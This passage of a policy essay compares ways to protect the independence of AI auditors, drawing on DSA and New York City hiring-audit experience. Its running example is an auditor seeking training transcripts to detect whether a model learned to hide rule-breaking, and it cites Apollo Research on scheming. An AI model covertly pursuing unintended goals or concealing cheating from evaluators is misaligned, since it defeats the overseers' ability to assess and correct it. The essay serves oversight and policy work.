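Platforms published the first audits under the Digital Services Act in late 2024. Large accounting and consulting firms did most of them. In some of these reports, the auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. Some other duties were hard to audit because the detailed rules weren't ready. For example, the Commission didn't adopt its rules on giving approved researchers access to platforms' internal data until 2025.

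These gaps don't show that platforms refused to hand over evidence, because an auditor may have had everything it asked for and still not wanted to state a conclusion during an investigation. Reporting a violation might help the Commission fine the auditor's client, and the auditor would look careless if it found no violation and the Commission later disagreed. The public gets the least help from the audit on the issues that most worry the regulator, and a wider right of access wouldn't change that.

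Auditors also depend on platforms to define some of the standards they use. The European Commission requires audit criteria to draw on the benchmarks that a platform uses to monitor its own compliance. Suppose a platform aims to review 80% of reports about harm to children within two days, and reaches that target. The auditor may think two days is too slow, but if the auditor accepts that the platform has complied according to its benchmark, it records its doubts in a conclusion of "positive with comments".

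This rule has a practical purpose, because the Digital Services Act often requires "reasonable" measures without setting a number. But it also means that a platform that sets itself a weak target and keeps excellent records could receive a better conclusion than one that narrowly misses a demanding target, so the auditor's comments are worth reading. Auditors in Illinois could face the same problem when they assess an AI developer against the framework it wrote.

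The published reports at least show where an auditor didn't reach a conclusion. The Commission could then clarify the rule if every auditor left the same duty unassessed, or ask a platform what had gone wrong if only its auditor did.

### New York City's missing audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using software that plays a large part in deciding whom to hire or promote unless the software has been independently audited within the past year. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the software.

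For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers. The students found 18 reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit that the students could find.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that a human had enough influence over the final decision. The law leaves that judgement to employers, and outsiders usually can't check it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell from the absence of an audit whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the rules.

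As in Dye's model, employers may prefer publishing no audit to publishing a bad one. Fines start at $500 and reach $1,500 for later violations, while an audit showing that the software favours men could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. Published audits therefore probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

Even when an employer hires an auditor, the auditor may not get the evidence it needs. Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and found that auditors had trouble getting data. A software company may have built the hiring tool, while the employers that use it hold the records of who applied and who got the job. Local Law 144 requires the employer to obtain an audit, but it doesn't entitle the auditor to demand records from the employer or the software company.

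Suppose a software company hires an auditor and asks 20 customers for their hiring data, and only the eight with the most balanced results agree. The auditor could calculate every figure correctly and still publish an average that makes the tool look fairer than it is. The city lets auditors use test data when there isn't enough historical data, but test candidates may differ from the people who actually apply. An auditor with a right to the records could choose its own sample from all 20 customers.

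The interviews covered a small group, so they can't show how often auditors had to work with poor data. Auditors who struggled may also have been more willing to talk. But the law's text supports their account, because under it an auditor who doesn't receive the data can only persuade, complain or leave.

The city also did little to find employers that ignored the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. These were not proven violations, but a few borderline judgements can't explain the difference.

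The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. Few rejected candidates would know that software had ranked them, let alone that it lacked an audit. Operators on the city's helpline sent 75% of test calls from the comptroller's staff to the wrong place, so a person who suspected a violation might have struggled to report it.

A right to data would have improved the audits that employers commissioned, but it wouldn't have produced the missing ones. The reform in Gujarat didn't produce missing audits either. Someone outside the company has to know which companies must submit an audit and act when one doesn't.

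Illinois should find it easier than New York City did to identify companies without a published audit report. Large frontier developers must register with the state from January 2027, and the state must publish a list of those that have filed. Once audits begin, anyone can compare that list with the published reports. It will be much harder to detect that a company withheld a file from its auditor, unless the auditor reports the refusal.

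## Ways to protect independence, compared

Some proposals to protect AI auditors would improve the contract between auditor and developer. Others would change who chooses and pays the auditor, or let someone other than the developer decide on access.

To see how each would work, suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model learned during training to hide rule-breaking. The auditor asks for 2,000 training transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did as it practised tasks and earned rewards. The developer refuses because the transcripts would reveal its tasks and scoring methods, which it treats as trade secrets.

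Apollo Research argues that tests of the finished model won't be enough to assess scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. It wants outsiders to examine training transcripts, reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. A model that had learned to hide cheating might behave perfectly in the final tests, but the transcripts could show when the cheating began. Developers also have a reasonable case for restricting access, because a rival could learn from those transcripts how to train a better model.

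### Better contract terms

A developer and an auditor could sign a better contract without waiting for a new law or institution. The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on minimum conditions on 18 September 2026 with more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Reuters reported that more than 200 researchers had signed by October.

The signatories want embedded evaluators to have the same access as a developer's highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. The developer could redact reports to protect critical intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, but only through a time-limited process.

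Under these terms, a developer can cite trade secrets to request redactions in a report, but not to withhold files from the auditor. The auditor in the example would read the transcripts, and the developer could then ask the auditor to omit passages that reveal the developer's methods. By contrast, Mother Jones reported that OpenAI's agreement with Apollo lets OpenAI withhold information to protect intellectual property. OpenAI could therefore refuse to share the transcripts without breaking the agreement.

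The time limit would need careful drafting, because it might mean only that the developer has 30 days to request redactions, which could then last forever. A stronger clause would also make the redactions expire. A training method that is valuable today may be common knowledge in two years, and lifting the redactions then would let readers check the evidence behind the auditor's old conclusions.

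The AI Evaluator Forum wants conditions like these to become standard, and points to AEF-1, an existing set of terms, as an example. The Forum counts work by METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early adoption. A shared standard would spare evaluators from negotiating alone and make unusual restrictions easier to notice. But an evaluator can adopt a standard even if its client does not, and SecureBio still needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review.

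METR made its own proposal on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its terms. According to Reuters, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would help because auditors often don't know which records to request. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, quoted by NPR, said employees "help you find your blind spots". In the example, an engineer might mention that the strangest transcripts came from a week the auditor hadn't asked about.

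Some principles restrict the auditor instead of the developer. Apollo Research's *Our norms* requires staff with a financial interest in an organisation to stay out of Apollo's evaluation of it. Apollo also refuses work that would misrepresent its research. These rules reduce the risk of biased judgement, but they don't help an auditor get the transcripts.

OpenAI published its own principles in September. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists clearly defined and agreed requests, transparent methods, competent and independent evaluators, and responsible publication. Under the principles, access should be proportionate and respect legal, security and intellectual property constraints. Reuters reported that OpenAI also said assessors should control their findings.

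OpenAI and the evaluators therefore agree on many points, including that evaluators should disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. They disagree about whether intellectual property can limit what an auditor reads. OpenAI could sincerely argue that a request for 2,000 transcripts is disproportionate and offer 50 instead. If it also chose which 50, the auditor might learn very little.

A strong contract could set out what happens next. The deadlines below are illustrative:

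1. The developer has five working days to supply the transcripts or name the exception that allows it to refuse.
2. If it refuses, the auditor can appeal to a committee of the developer's board, which has another five working days to decide.
3. If the committee upholds the refusal, the auditor can immediately publish what it asked for, the developer's reason and the conclusion it couldn't reach.

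The dispute would end within two weeks, and the public would learn that nobody outside the company had checked whether the model learned to hide rule-breaking. The committee would make the final decision. Its members may be more willing than managers to hear bad news, but they have a duty to protect the company's secrets.

The main drawback for developers is the risk of leaks, which evaluators can reduce through their own rules. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This limits how many people could leak a secret, though those researchers will still remember what they read.

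A more serious objection is that contracts are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes an auditor's report can refuse to sign another contract with that auditor. In their letter, the evaluators ask for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, but neither would require a developer to invite the auditor back.

Longer contracts would partly protect independence. If a developer agreed to three yearly audits at once, it couldn't punish the auditor for the first report by cancelling the second audit. In the leverage condition, this lowers q, the amount by which publishing raises the chance of losing access. The protection would weaken near the end of the contract, unless the developer had to decide on renewal before seeing the last report.

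Supporters of better contracts can also point out that negotiation has already improved the terms. METR noted that earlier agreements had required it to submit certain evaluation reports for review and approval, while the companies in its Frontier Risk Report had no right to approve the public version. But METR said it hadn't designed this pilot to provide robust accountability.

The improvement has been uneven, and developers can reverse it. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the developers' industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, describes practices for third-party assessments that its members implement "where appropriate". Without an outside requirement, each member decides when those practices are appropriate.

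### Changing who chooses and pays

A contract that grants broad access may not help much if the auditor is reluctant to use it. An auditor who depends on the developer might accept 50 transcripts without complaint, even when entitled to all 2,000. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines deep access with rules on who may audit a developer and on what terms.

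One proposal is for an industry of private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, to verify developers' safety and security claims. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. People moving between developers and auditors would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a developer to shop for a lenient auditor, because it couldn't offer the work to whoever accepted the weakest terms.

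Several of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could benefit from a larger market for audits. Still, the rules on cooling-off periods and disclosure would restrict these organisations as well as their competitors. The paper states that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim.

#### How much confidence an audit deserves

Brundage and colleagues also want every audit to state how much confidence readers can place in it. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

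| Level | What it means | Is it possible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system | Yes. Recommended as a starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
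| AAL-3 | The auditor takes even less for granted and examines more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

The levels could help with a problem in AI Lab Watch's ratings, where a low mark could reflect secrecy as well as risk. With a separate grade for confidence, the auditor could write that it had found no sign of hidden rule-breaking, but that the missing transcripts limited the audit to AAL-1. A developer that wanted AAL-2 would then have a reason to provide the transcripts.

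The labels could also mislead people. A customer who sees "AAL-1" in an advertisement may take it as a safety grade, when it describes only how thorough the audit was. And the assurance level relies on the auditor's honesty about what it couldn't examine, so an auditor that depends on the developer could inflate the level as easily as the finding.

An audit can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and to withdraw those conclusions automatically when the conditions change. If a developer retrained the model in the example, the old conclusion about its transcripts would lapse. The developer would need the auditor again and would find it harder to rely indefinitely on one favourable report.

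#### Assigned auditors and shared funds

At a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury criticised a system in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Hiring an outsider doesn't fully solve this if the company can choose one whose methods it likes. A neutral body could assign auditors instead, as the researchers did in Gujarat, where assignment, central payment and surprise checks together cut false readings by about 80%.

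Random selection is less effective when few auditors are qualified. Suppose six organisations can audit a frontier developer, but only two understand training transcripts well enough for this job. A random draw would still give the developer a 50% chance of getting the one it preferred. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations could subcontract work or form consortia when none has all the necessary expertise. A consortium would also make the result depend less on one organisation's relationship with the developer.

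Payment arrangements differ even among Anthropic's evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. The nonprofits' independence would then depend on having donors who can afford the work and will accept any result.

METR says it is funded mostly by donations and doesn't accept any made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. This funding model makes it hard for a developer to put financial pressure on METR, but donors can have preferences too. Someone who gives because they fear AI may be more impressed by an alarming report than by a reassuring one.

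Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support the field, and that frontier companies should pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. If five developers contributed equally, one that was angry about a report could cut the fund's budget by a fifth by leaving, whereas a developer that paid its auditor directly could withdraw the whole fee.

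The plan relies on the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, to convene the first members of the fund that would pay their auditors and to provide its first money. The Forum might appoint people who prefer lenient auditors. Independent trustees would reduce this risk, but a compulsory levy would help more, because a developer couldn't stop paying after a harsh report. The US already funds most of the PCAOB's work this way.

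#### More than one auditor

The AI Evaluator Forum wants developers to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements with each other and with the company's own employees. The evidence that competition encourages leniency comes from garages and rating agencies, where drivers and bond issuers could choose which result to use. By contrast, a developer that has to accept three audits gains nothing from one lenient auditor if all three reports appear.

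OpenAI also expects several evaluations to run in parallel, some for weeks or months, according to Punto Informatico. But its current assessors mostly study different questions, so readers can't compare their answers. A disagreement could reveal that one auditor had been too generous only if both had examined the same training run. Duplicate audits would be expensive, so a developer might reasonably reserve them for the most dangerous questions.

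#### Insurers and government buyers

An insurer has a financial reason to want an accurate audit, because it has to pay if the developer causes harm. If the developer won't show the transcripts, the insurer can also charge more or exclude the risk from the policy without proving anything.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks, and to require explicit cover for those risks when buying from frontier developers. Two of the authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has an interest in this market. The paper also recommends making audits a condition of government contracts, especially in areas like health and defence. A developer that refused an auditor might then miss out on those contracts.

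An insurer has a financial reason to prevent only the losses it covers. If its policy pays up to $500 million, it would bear 5% of a $10 billion disaster. It may also want a lenient audit so that it can sell more policies, and it could keep the report to itself. Insurers seem better suited to pressing for audits of common, moderate harms than to representing the public on catastrophic ones.

#### Someone to inspect the auditors

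Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve its standards, and the nonprofit could revoke the accreditation of auditors that do poor work. They also want developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of how good different auditors are.

Studies of the PCAOB suggest that auditors do better work when someone can inspect it. An AI auditor who accepted 50 transcripts picked by the developer would have to explain that choice to an inspector, perhaps a year later. The inspector could tell whether the auditor had asked for more, even if the developer kept the other transcripts secret. The developer might object that the auditor's files contain its secrets. To keep this objection from blocking inspections, the government could accredit only auditors whose contracts let inspectors read all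 of the auditor's files.

#### What would happen to the request

If the auditor were assigned and paid from a shared fund, the developer could still refuse to release the transcripts on the day it received the request. But the auditor would have little to lose by describing the refusal plainly. The public would read about it when the report came out, perhaps a few months later, and would see a lower assurance level beside the finding.

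An insurer might get the transcripts sooner if the developer needed to renew its policy, but the public might never hear about it. If the developer didn't need to renew, the auditor would still have a stronger reason to be honest, but would have no more evidence than before.

### Changing who decides on access

With a legal right of access, the auditor wouldn't have to persuade the developer that the transcripts matter, and the developer would break the law by withholding them without a valid exception. The right would also apply to developers that would never sign a good voluntary contract. Financial auditors in the UK have had such a right for decades.

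The drawback is that lawmakers have to define the right before they know what future auditors will need. A statute written in 2023 might have covered model weights and test results but not the messages that AI agents leave for each other, which were central to the Hugging Face investigation. Broad wording avoids this problem but can lead to disputes. An Illinois auditor in 2028 could argue that the 2,000 transcripts are "reasonably necessary", and the developer could argue that 50 are enough.

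The main objection to a statutory right is that it may be slow or weak in practice. An auditor who has to wait for a court might finish the audit before learning whether it was entitled to the evidence, and a developer might accept a small fine rather than release a valuable secret. Lawmakers could attach a consequence to refusal that doesn't depend on a court ruling. The SEC does this by treating accounts as not properly audited when the auditor qualifies its opinion because evidence is missing.

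#### A neutral arbiter

An arbiter could settle such disputes faster. It would need security clearance or an equivalent check, and enough technical knowledge to judge whether the transcripts contain a trade secret. It could not work for or hold investments in any developer. It might read a sample of the transcripts in the developer's office and decide within ten working days. It could order full access, allow the auditor to read the transcripts without copying them, or accept the developer's refusal.

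This would also help an honest developer, because readers could see from a published ruling that an outsider had found the developer's refusal justified. The arbiter could publish that ruling without revealing the secret.

The earlier example of developers that make false excuses suggests that an arbiter would also need the power to impose a penalty. Suppose one developer in ten truly can't open its records. About 24% of the others refuse too, hoping to pass for one of them. If an arbiter checks half of all refusals at random and orders access where the excuse is false, auditors get half of the wrongly withheld records. But just as many developers still make false excuses, because one that is caught is no worse off than if it had given access at once.

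Now suppose a developer that loses also receives a penalty equivalent to 10 points of reputation. The share that refuses without good reason falls from about 24% to 15%, and the arbiter still opens half of their records. The penalty could be a fine or a public finding of bad faith.

Finding suitable arbiters would be hard, because the people who understand frontier training best have often worked for developers or hope to. The cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors could apply to arbiters too. A small permanent panel would probably be safer than letting the two sides pick a new arbiter for each dispute, since an arbiter who wants more work might favour the developer, which will have many disputes, over the auditor, which will have only a few.

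#### Government examiners

A government could avoid the dispute by sending its own examiners. They wouldn't need the developer's approval to return next year, and the law could give them the same right to the transcripts that bank examiners have to a bank's records.

Governments already have some experience testing AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements. But without legal powers, government testers can be refused access just as private ones can. Anthropic, for example, declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

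Examiners can also lose their independence from the government. In 2025 the American centre's mandate shifted towards national security, including possible weaknesses in adversaries' AI systems. This shows how a change in political priorities can affect what government testers look for. Government testing bodies may also struggle to match developers' salaries. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors partly because they don't want to rely entirely on governments for expertise and speed.

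A mixed system might deal with some of these problems. The government could hold the right of access and appoint private specialists to use it, as the European Commission can under the AI Act. The specialists would then be freer to criticise the developer than to criticise the government.

#### Protection for researchers nobody invited

Researchers can study a released model without the developer's records, but they may still need its permission. In March 2024, researchers published an open letter calling for a "safe harbor" that would protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and account suspensions. 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell'AI* explains that the terms of service of companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta often prohibited research on vulnerabilities. Enforcement varied, but a researcher could lose an account with no formal way to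 appeal.

A developer's power to suspend accounts could deter researchers who need the same account for other work, even if the developer never uses that power. A safe harbour would reduce this fear and let researchers choose their own questions. It could also keep invited auditors honest, because if an outsider breaks a model's safeguards a week after an auditor reports that they are strong, readers will ask why the auditor failed to break them.

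Developers worry that attackers would claim to be researchers. To address this, Brundage and colleagues would protect only people who follow established good practice, and would ensure that victims of real harm still have someone to sue. Even a generous safe harbour wouldn't help an outsider obtain the 2,000 transcripts. An outsider could look for signs of hidden rule-breaking in the finished model, but Apollo expects it to be hardest to find there.

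### Making access safer to grant

Secure facilities can support any of these options. They can remove a developer's best reason for refusing access, although they don't determine the outcome of a dispute over it. The auditor could read the transcripts on an offline computer in the developer's office, and the developer could check the auditor's notes for listed secrets before the notes leave the building.

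Hurel and colleagues sort such protections into technical, procedural and contractual measures, and assign each one to the developer, the evaluator or both. For example, the developer might log what the evaluator opens, and the evaluator might limit which of its staff can take part. If something goes wrong, or a developer says that sharing is unsafe, an arbiter could use this division to ask which measure is missing and who should supply it.

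The precautions have to let the auditor work effectively. An auditor who has to read 2,000 transcripts but can't search them or keep notes may do little better than one who has only 50. The auditor also needs to be able to choose which transcripts to open, because a selective sample is still unrepresentative when it is read in a secure room.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes a "mutual privacy problem", which arises when the auditor and the developer each need information that the other wants to keep private. If the auditor runs a confidential test on the developer's computers, the developer may see the questions and train its next model to pass. If the auditor runs the test elsewhere, the developer has to give up control of the model. A technical system that hides the questions from the developer and the model's weights from the auditor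 would help both.

For material that is too sensitive to share directly, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing it to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. An AI summary of the transcripts would protect the developer's methods well, but the auditor would have to trust the summary. Mother Jones reported that Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face attack, wrote that his team's analysis agents produced work that was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". An auditor should at least be able to compare some summaries with the originals.

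#### The transcripts again

If the auditor had a legal right of access, a panel of arbiters and a secure room, the developer would have to hand over the transcripts or defend its refusal to the panel, which could rule within ten working days. If the panel sided with the auditor, the auditor would start reading the transcripts on the developer's premises. The public would later learn the auditor's conclusions, though probably not how the developer scored the model's work. If the panel accepted the refusal, the public would learn that an outsider had checked the developer's reason for it.

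A legal right alone could be much slower, because the auditor or the state might have to go to court, and the case could easily outlast the audit. A government examiner with strong powers would decide for itself and could have the transcripts within days, but it might tell the public nothing unless it took action against the developer.

### The options side by side

The table shows which form of developer control each option would remove or limit. Most of the evidence comes from other industries, and few of these options have been tested directly in AI.

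| Option | Control point it changes | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Access by default, with listed exceptions | Records and interviews | METR found an understatement at Anthropic by reading a private report. Nobody has compared broad and narrow terms directly |
| Time-limited redaction | Publication | Studies of drug trials show how often sponsors hold broader rights, but not whether a time limit works |
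| Published refusals | Records and publication | KPMG's list of gaps at Wirecard alarmed investors. In experiments, many readers weren't suspicious enough of silence |
| No retaliation | Future invitations | METR and Redwood admitted to a related pressure. No direct test of a ban |
| Unredacted report to a board committee | Publication inside the company | Long use in financial auditing. Untested for AI |
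| Assigned auditors | Choice of auditor | Strong results in Gujarat, but only as part of a package |
| Pooled funding | Payment | The same package in Gujarat. Bond ratings also rose when issuers began to pay |
| Philanthropic funding | Payment | METR has criticised a developer that gives it access, which is encouraging but only one case |
| Several auditors at once | Choice of auditor and publication | Theory supports it if every report appears. Competition made vehicle tests more lenient |
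| Insurers as clients | Choice of auditor and payment | Little direct evidence. Ratings paid for by investors had a bias of their own |
| A body that inspects auditors | None directly, but it makes a softened finding easier to discover | Moderate evidence from PCAOB inspections abroad |
| A legal right of access | Records, and interviews if the law covers them | Established in UK company audits and EU platform audits, with no clean measure of its effect |
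| A neutral arbiter | Refusals of records | Economic theory only |
| Government examiners | Choice of auditor, scope and records | Long use in banking, with failures such as Silicon Valley Bank |
| Legal protection for outside researchers | Choice of who tests released models | Plausible argument, no measured effect |
| Secure facilities | The security reasons for refusing records | Expert judgement, including that of Hurel and colleagues |
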